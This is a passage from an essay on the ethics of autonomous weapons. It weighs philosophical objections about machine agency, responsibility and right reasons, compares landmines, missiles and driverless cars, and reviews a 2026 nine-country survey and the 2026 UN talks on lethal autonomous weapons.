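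Himmelreich's account supports Robillard's conclusion but undermines Robillard's claim that the critics are incoherent. Himmelreich thinks the weapon decides, in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red. He calls such a machine a "merely minimal agent", which can form beliefs, decide and act but can't be responsible for what it does. Animals are like this too. A sheepdog decides which sheep to chase, but if it chases one off a cliff, we hold the farmer responsible. Robillard could reply that the dog isn't a genuine decision-maker. But if only something that can be responsible counts as a genuine decision-maker, the critics can coherently say that the weapon makes the kind of decisions a dog makes.

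### Eggert on "autonomised" harming

In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) suggests there may be a third possibility. Harming is "autonomised" when an algorithm decides whether to harm anyone, and whom. Eggert thinks Robillard underestimates how far the machine's actions are its own. She also points out that a system can be partly autonomous, doing some things by itself and others under human control.

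Her main puzzle concerns rights. We usually think that someone violates your right not to be killed by failing in a duty not to kill you. A machine has no duties, so if we can't trace the lorry driver's death to a human who failed in a duty, it is unclear how anyone or anything has violated his right.

Eggert considers three answers and finds them all unsatisfying. The first is that the driver had bad luck, as if the wind had blown a runaway trolley into him. This gives his right too little weight, and would leave his family with a weaker claim to compensation. The second comes from the philosopher Judith Thomson, who held that a right can be violated even when no responsible agent is involved. Her critics replied that a falling boulder can't violate anyone's rights. The third is that engineers could design the machine to act as though it had duties, but it would still not recognise that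 something morally important was at stake, or want to get the decision right.

Eggert suggests that we might recognise "autonomising" as a new category alongside doing harm and allowing it. You do harm if you shoot someone, and you allow harm if you watch someone drown when you could have pulled them out. Autonomising a death might be as serious as doing harm, but we would still distinguish what we do from what happens, as we do with allowing harm.

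This is only a sketch, and Eggert doesn't say how to judge particular cases by it. But it seems a better third possibility than a machine that is half responsible, because it describes something people do. Robillard could accept it and still say the army is responsible for the driver's death. The army would be responsible for letting an algorithm choose him, which isn't quite the same as shooting him.

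The new category also creates a danger that Eggert calls "perverting permissibility". Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops a trolley that would kill five others. Suppose this is wrong partly because of what it shows about the person who pushes him. If a robot pushed him instead, that part of the wrong would be missing, and people might use machines to do what they are not permitted to do themselves. Eggert suggests focusing on the victim, with rules such as "never kill civilians". Robillard could answer more simply that if the robot is a tool, whoever put it on the bridge to push people is pushing them.

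### Restating the objections

Robillard's dilemma gives the critics a reason to restate their objections, though it doesn't refute them. If a weapon decides only as a sheepdog does, it is strange to require it to have moral reasons. Critics can instead say that people shouldn't arrange for someone to be killed when nobody capable of having moral reasons has chosen that person as a target.

They can restate the codifiability argument too. If the robot that clears a town is a tool, the people who program and send it have to make its moral decisions in advance. If they can't write their moral judgment down as rules, they will leave some of those decisions unmade. When the robot shoots an armed man who has a family sheltering behind him, perhaps nobody decided that this was acceptable.

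These versions are better because they don't require a theory of machine agency, but they also apply to more weapons, including ordinary landmines, whose victims nobody chooses either.

### Missiles and landmines

An objection proves too much if it also condemns things that seem perfectly acceptable. The table shows which objections apply to some other machines. The "smart" landmine is an imaginary one that explodes only under enemy soldiers.

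| Objection | Homing missile | Ordinary landmine | Smart landmine | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine chooses a victim without moral reasons | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Nobody capable of moral reasons chose the victim | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Perhaps nobody is responsible for a death | Rarely | Yes, for Sparrow | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can decide to spare the target | Only after launch | Yes | Yes | There is no target |
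| Soldiers haven't agreed to be its targets | No | No | Yes | There is no target |

Homing missiles are the easiest case for critics. A gunner firing a Javelin picks a tank, and the missile steers itself there by infrared. Like a bullet, the missile can't be called back once it is fired. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that "fire and forget" weapons like the Javelin raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

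Other missiles leave more to the machine. Sparrow also described an American weapon then under development, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, which was meant to search 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and choose how to set its own warhead. No person would have chosen which launcher it hit. But as in the submarine hunt, a commander who wanted every launcher in the area destroyed would have left it almost no moral decisions. The objections therefore seem to get stronger as people leave more moral questions open, and to be strongest for the robot in the town. Critics can accept this, since a pro tanto reason may be weak in one case and strong in another.

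In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, lists homing missiles among the many autonomous systems already in use. He calls autonomous weapons tools but also says they can make life-or-death decisions. Robillard would call this confused, but it may just be a loose way of talking about a very mixed group, if some weapons leave their users many more decisions than others do.

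Landmines are a harder case. Sparrow accepts that his argument condemns anti-personnel mines, and thinks they are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who they kill. Many people already think these mines are wrong, so this result seems acceptable. But the usual explanation is that mines kill soldiers and civilians alike. To separate the two explanations, suppose an army lays mines on a fenced military island where only enemy soldiers ever walk, and removes them after the war. Nobody has chosen which soldiers will die, but these mines seem much less objectionable than mines in a village. So landmines are probably wrong mostly because of what they do to civilians.

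Purves and colleagues think their objection applies to the smart mine but not the ordinary one, because only the smart mine chooses whom to kill, though it may still be the better weapon. This distinction looks doubtful in the island case, where both kinds of mine would kill the same soldiers and neither would have moral reasons for doing so. It is hard to see why a soldier should mind more about the mine that checked his uniform first. Under the restated objection, he has the same complaint about both, that nobody capable of having moral reasons chose him. This seems more sensible, because otherwise an army could remove a moral objection to its mines by taking out the sensors that protect civilians.

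### Driverless cars

A driverless car may also have to choose whom to endanger. If its brakes fail, it might have to steer towards either a cyclist or a wall, and it has no moral reasons for preferring one to the other. Dombrovszki reports that Purves and colleagues give two reasons for treating cars differently. People build cars for peaceful purposes, and cars rarely make lethal choices, whereas weapons make them all the time. Purves and colleagues also say they wouldn't be very troubled if their argument did rule out driverless cars, because we should hold any machine that decides matters of life and death to a high standard.

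The point about rarity is weaker than it looks, because cars constantly distribute risk even if they rarely face a dramatic choice between two victims. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* observes that a car that leaves extra room for trucks passes some risk to other road users, who haven't agreed to it and may not know. Suppose this habit adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a cyclist for every kilometre driven, and a company's cars drive 10 billion kilometres a year. About ten more cyclists would die each year. If the habit also prevents thirty deaths a year in collisions with trucks, it has the same effect as a decision that saves thirty people and kills ten others, even if the cars learned the habit from examples and nobody at the company considered the question.

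Dombrovszki accuses critics of holding autonomous weapons and self-driving cars to a double standard. They worry that hackers will take over weapons, but hackers could also take over cars, which are surrounded by civilians. They doubt that a weapon can recognise a combatant, but many people expect cars to understand a police officer directing traffic and to predict what careless drivers will do. Philosophers try to work out who is responsible when a car kills someone, but call for a ban when the same question arises about a weapon. He concludes that unless someone finds a morally relevant difference, we should either welcome autonomous weapons along with other potentially lethal AI or reject all of it.

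He is largely right about these objections. If uncertainty about who is responsible is only a problem to solve for self-driving cars, it can't be a decisive reason against autonomous weapons unless something else distinguishes the two. Hacking is a contingent worry for both.

His reply to Purves and colleagues is less successful. He argues that combatants are legitimate targets, so a comparison of how often cars and weapons kill should count only the non-combatants each kills by accident. But Purves and colleagues object to a machine choosing lawful targets too, as their example of the sociopathic soldier shows, so leaving out those deaths assumes their objection is mistaken. He also says that the purpose of a weapon in a just war is to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner, which is as good a purpose as making roads safer. That may be so, but the weapon, unlike the car, achieves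 its purpose by killing people.

This seems to be the difference Dombrovszki was looking for. A weapon that kills an enemy soldier has done what its makers built it to do, but a car that hits a cyclist has failed. Objections about what we owe to someone we attack, such as whether she gave up her right not to be targeted, therefore don't apply to cars, because nobody is targeting the cyclist.

The people these machines endanger are also in different positions. Eggert suggests that it may be fair for a car to put people at risk if they stand to benefit from such cars and would reasonably consent. The cyclist may be safer overall once fewer drunk drivers are on the road. She could still have a complaint if the cars protected their passengers by making cyclists less safe. Eggert also points out that some people will die who would have lived with human drivers. An enemy soldier gets no comparable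 benefit from the weapon that targets him, unless it spares him when he surrenders and a human wouldn't have. The villagers around him may benefit if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, but only if the war would have happened anyway.

The objections from right reasons and responsibility still apply to driverless cars to some extent. Purves and colleagues accept this, because the lives these cars save could outweigh a pro tanto reason against them. So, contrary to what Dombrovszki claims, we don't have to accept both technologies or reject both. But anyone who accepts driverless cars because they would save enough lives should be able to say how many lives an autonomous weapon would have to save to be acceptable.

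## How far do the public and governments rely on objections of principle?

Several objections of principle start from the fact that many people already dislike autonomous weapons. Purves and colleagues try to defend this widespread aversion, and Sparrow's fallback argument about respect depends on it. A 2026 survey suggests that the aversion exists but is fairly mild and limited to weapons that kill by themselves. Governments argued about a treaty that year, and they agreed mostly that the weapons must comply with the existing law of armed conflict.

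### A survey in nine countries

In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), who designed the questions on military AI, reported the results in *Beyond Killer Robots*.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. In another, AI identified possible targets for air strikes, and in a fifth it suggested attacks during combat. Only the sixth was an autonomous weapon, a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

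The autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, although the paper once gives it as 3.5.) An average near the middle may mean that most people have no strong view, or that enthusiasts and horrified opponents cancel each other out, and neither would amount to general revulsion.

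The same people said how far they agreed that no machine should ever decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons go against basic ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Jungherr and colleagues use agreement with these three statements to measure principled opposition to lethal autonomy. The table shows how closely this and two other attitudes went with support for military AI, after allowing for the rest. Zero means no connection, and a negative number means the attitude went with less support.

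| Attitude | All six uses | The autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Belief that AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Belief that AI is risky | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Principled opposition therefore doesn't extend to military AI in general. People who agreed with the statements were very slightly more favourable than others towards the three non-lethal uses. This makes sense if they object on principle to machines deciding to kill, because that principle gives them no reason to object to software that reads satellite images. If they had disliked all six uses, we might have suspected that they just disliked AI.

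More surprisingly, respondents who agreed more with the statements rated the autonomous weapon itself only slightly lower, according to an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance. Someone who thinks using such weapons is morally unacceptable should presumably find this one inappropriate. Jungherr and colleagues point out that they described a defensive system, and they expect a stronger connection for an offensive weapon. Some respondents may also have pictured "enemy units" as missiles or drones with nobody inside.

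Believing that AI benefits society predicted support for military AI much better than principled opposition did. People who thought AI risky were also more favourable to military AI, which the researchers hadn't expected. These respondents may have feared that rival countries would get it first, or regarded AI as both dangerous and useful, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

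### Would a better weapon change people's minds?

Jungherr and colleagues warn that their three statements don't measure opposition that depends on outcomes, such as how many civilians a weapon would kill or what an enemy is building. Measuring that would have required questions that varied those outcomes.

The statements probably also measure more than opposition of principle. Someone who expects machines to shoot the wrong people may agree for that reason that they should never make decisions about life and death. An absolute rule can have a practical reason, as when we tell children never to cross the road without looking because a car might hit them. The test for an objection of principle requires respondents to imagine a weapon that achieves its aim with the fewest possible casualties, and nobody asked them to do this.

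Experiments can better test how far people rely on principle by telling different people different things about the same weapon. Jungherr and colleagues cite work by Horowitz and Maxey, also from 2026, which concludes that some opposition comes from moral conviction about removing humans from decisions about killing and some depends on expected results. They also cite research linking perceived competition and the behaviour of adversaries to greater support for autonomous weapons. This fits their own survey, in which people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland who trusted Russia less were more favourable to military AI. But that is a correlation across all six uses of military AI in the survey, so it doesn't show that a threat makes anyone give up a principle about killing.

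Someone can object to autonomous weapons on principle and still accept one that saves enough lives. Suppose researchers told half their respondents that an autonomous weapon would kill twice as many civilians as human soldiers would, and the other half that it would kill half as many, and that 60 percent of the first group but only 35 percent of the second opposed using it. The 25-point difference would not show that 25 percent of people had no objection of principle, because some of them could hold a pro tanto objection, which is a reason against using the weapon that other reasons can outweigh.

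Researchers would do better to start by asking people to choose between an autonomous weapon and a remote operator who would hit exactly the same targets. Anyone who preferred the operator would have a reason other than casualties. The researchers could then tell people that the machine would save one civilian, then five, then twenty, and record when each person switched. This would measure how much weight people give to the objection, a question Purves and colleagues left open when they called theirs strong.

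### What can a survey contribute to a moral argument?

A survey can't show whether it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, since most people could be mistaken. But some of the arguments depend on what people think. Sparrow's fallback argument, for example, works only if most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. The nine-country results are some evidence against this, because people who felt that way would be unlikely to give the weapon a middling rating. The evidence is weak, though, since nobody asked respondents how they would feel about being the target. The survey also left out Ukraine and other countries at war, where people might have a clearer idea of what such an attack is like.

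Surveys could also test the reactions to imaginary cases that philosophers use as evidence. Purves and colleagues expect us to be uneasy about sending a sociopathic soldier to war, even if he follows the rules. Researchers could tell one group that he will come home after the war and another that he will never leave the front. If only the first group was uneasy, people would seem to be worried about living near him rather than about his lack of moral reasons.

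### What governments agreed in September 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a few countries can block what the rest want. After the 2021 review conference, Human Rights Watch said Russia, the United States, India and Israel were primarily responsible for preventing a majority from opening negotiations on binding rules.

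In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report by consensus. The official date of adoption is 4 September 2026, but the chair had stopped the clock and the talks ran into the next morning.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a few days later at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting, he said the experts had agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had long eluded them. They had also affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that users need control and human judgment to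 comply with it, and had listed measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The description depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair also explained that the description covers a weapon if its users specify only a class of targets and the weapon picks from them, but not if the users have identified a particular formation. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction.

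The agreed elements treat human judgment as a means of complying with the law. That reason for requiring it is contingent, because it would no longer apply if a machine could comply just as well on its own. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

The elements come closest to a principle where they address accountability. The Red Cross told the preparatory meeting that, according to the report, nobody can transfer accountability for decisions about autonomous weapons to a machine. This would be true however well the machine performed. But it only means that people must answer for using the weapon, and gives them no reason to avoid using it.

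Some widely supported ideas were cut from the text in the last week of talks. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch lists the deletions and blames them on Russia, the United States and others. The final text no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Panama, Ireland and Cuba all regretted the removal of ethical considerations. According to the Red Cross, the experts also left out two broadly supported bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

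### Which reasons are reasons of principle?

The Red Cross gives reasons of both kinds. It warns that users can't reliably predict or limit what autonomous weapons will do, which is a contingent objection because better engineering might solve the problem. Its proposed ban on weapons that target people sounds more like a principle, but someone could support the ban either because machines can't yet recognise a wounded soldier or because they think no machine should ever choose a person to kill.

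A ban limited to weapons that target people fits the first reason better in one respect. The limit makes more sense if the worry is about mistakes, since tanks are usually easier to identify than fighters. But if it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, it is hard to see why armour should make a difference, since a tank's crew can die just as an infantryman can. A defender of human dignity could reply that a machine that targets human bodies is especially degrading, but that would need its own argument, as objections about dignity generally do.

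Campaigners also combine contingent objections with objections of principle. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and weaker accountability. Most of these worries are contingent, but the coalition's director added that the weapons could undermine human dignity. In an earlier comment on the draft, Stop Killer Robots urged governments to "reject the automation of killing", a demand that an army can't meet by making its weapons more accurate.

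The Holy See, one of the 40 states that had called for new law by 2021, relies most openly on principle. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis wrote that the human capacity for moral judgment cannot be reduced to programming a machine. His argument is very close to that of Purves and colleagues, and learning machines raise the same difficulty for both. That June he told the G7 summit that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, an objection that doesn't depend on whether moral judgment can be written as rules.

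Russia and the United States mainly answer the contingent objections. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, because existing law already applies and the weapons have great advantages that could reduce harm. It wanted each country to decide for itself how humans should control them. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, and suggested that countries voluntarily share what they do to comply. If the weapons would spare civilians, that is a good answer to someone who fears for civilians, but not to the Pope, who could accept that the weapons save lives and still think a machine shouldn't choose whom to kill.

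The UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, has also raised mostly contingent concerns. In resolution 80/57 it warned that autonomous weapons might make conflicts start or escalate more easily and might reach armed groups. It also recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays the Associated Press. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries supporting a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly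 committee had backed a call for negotiations.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker outcome. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and will then recommend whether to make it binding. The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument "is still open", Anews reports. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

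The November decision creates no new restrictions, and the new mandate, like the September elements, is about compliance with existing law. Governments have agreed to keep discussing which weapons that law already forbids and which they should regulate, but they have not agreed that it is wrong for a machine to choose a person to kill.

### Why consensus favours existing law

Countries that disagree about moral theory can still agree on a rule. A government that cares only about casualties, one that believes in human dignity and one that wants to keep its officers in charge could all accept that weapons must not attack civilians, though they would probably never agree on why. The parties have also already accepted much of the law of armed conflict, so referring to it commits them to little more. If they agreed that machines must never choose human targets, some of them would have to give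 up weapons they may want.

This last point may explain more than disagreement about morality does. People can accept that a weapon should be predictable and reliable without holding a moral theory, yet the experts removed those words along with the reference to ethics. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, an earlier draft, also had a paragraph, partly about manufacturing, which said that states "shall refrain" from making autonomous weapons that they couldn't use lawfully. The chair explained in September, in a transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore deleted the paragraph. To reach consensus, the experts seem to have removed whatever might bind a reluctant government,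 whether the reason behind it was contingent or one of principle.

Singapore defended this caution on practical grounds at the preparatory meeting, arguing that binding rules would hardly be effective if the countries most capable of developing and using autonomous weapons stayed outside them. That is a real problem if the aim is to protect civilians, since those countries' weapons would remain unregulated. It matters less to someone who thinks it is wrong to use such weapons at all, because a country can refuse to use them whatever its rivals do. But that person also has reason to want other countries to stop, and may get further by supporting a rule about predictability than by insisting on a principle those countries reject.

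The reasons behind a rule could still matter later. Suppose the parties banned autonomous weapons that target people, some because the weapons were unpredictable and others because they thought such killing wrong in itself. If engineers then built a weapon that reliably spared everyone who surrendered, the first group might want to lift the ban, but the second would have no reason to agree.
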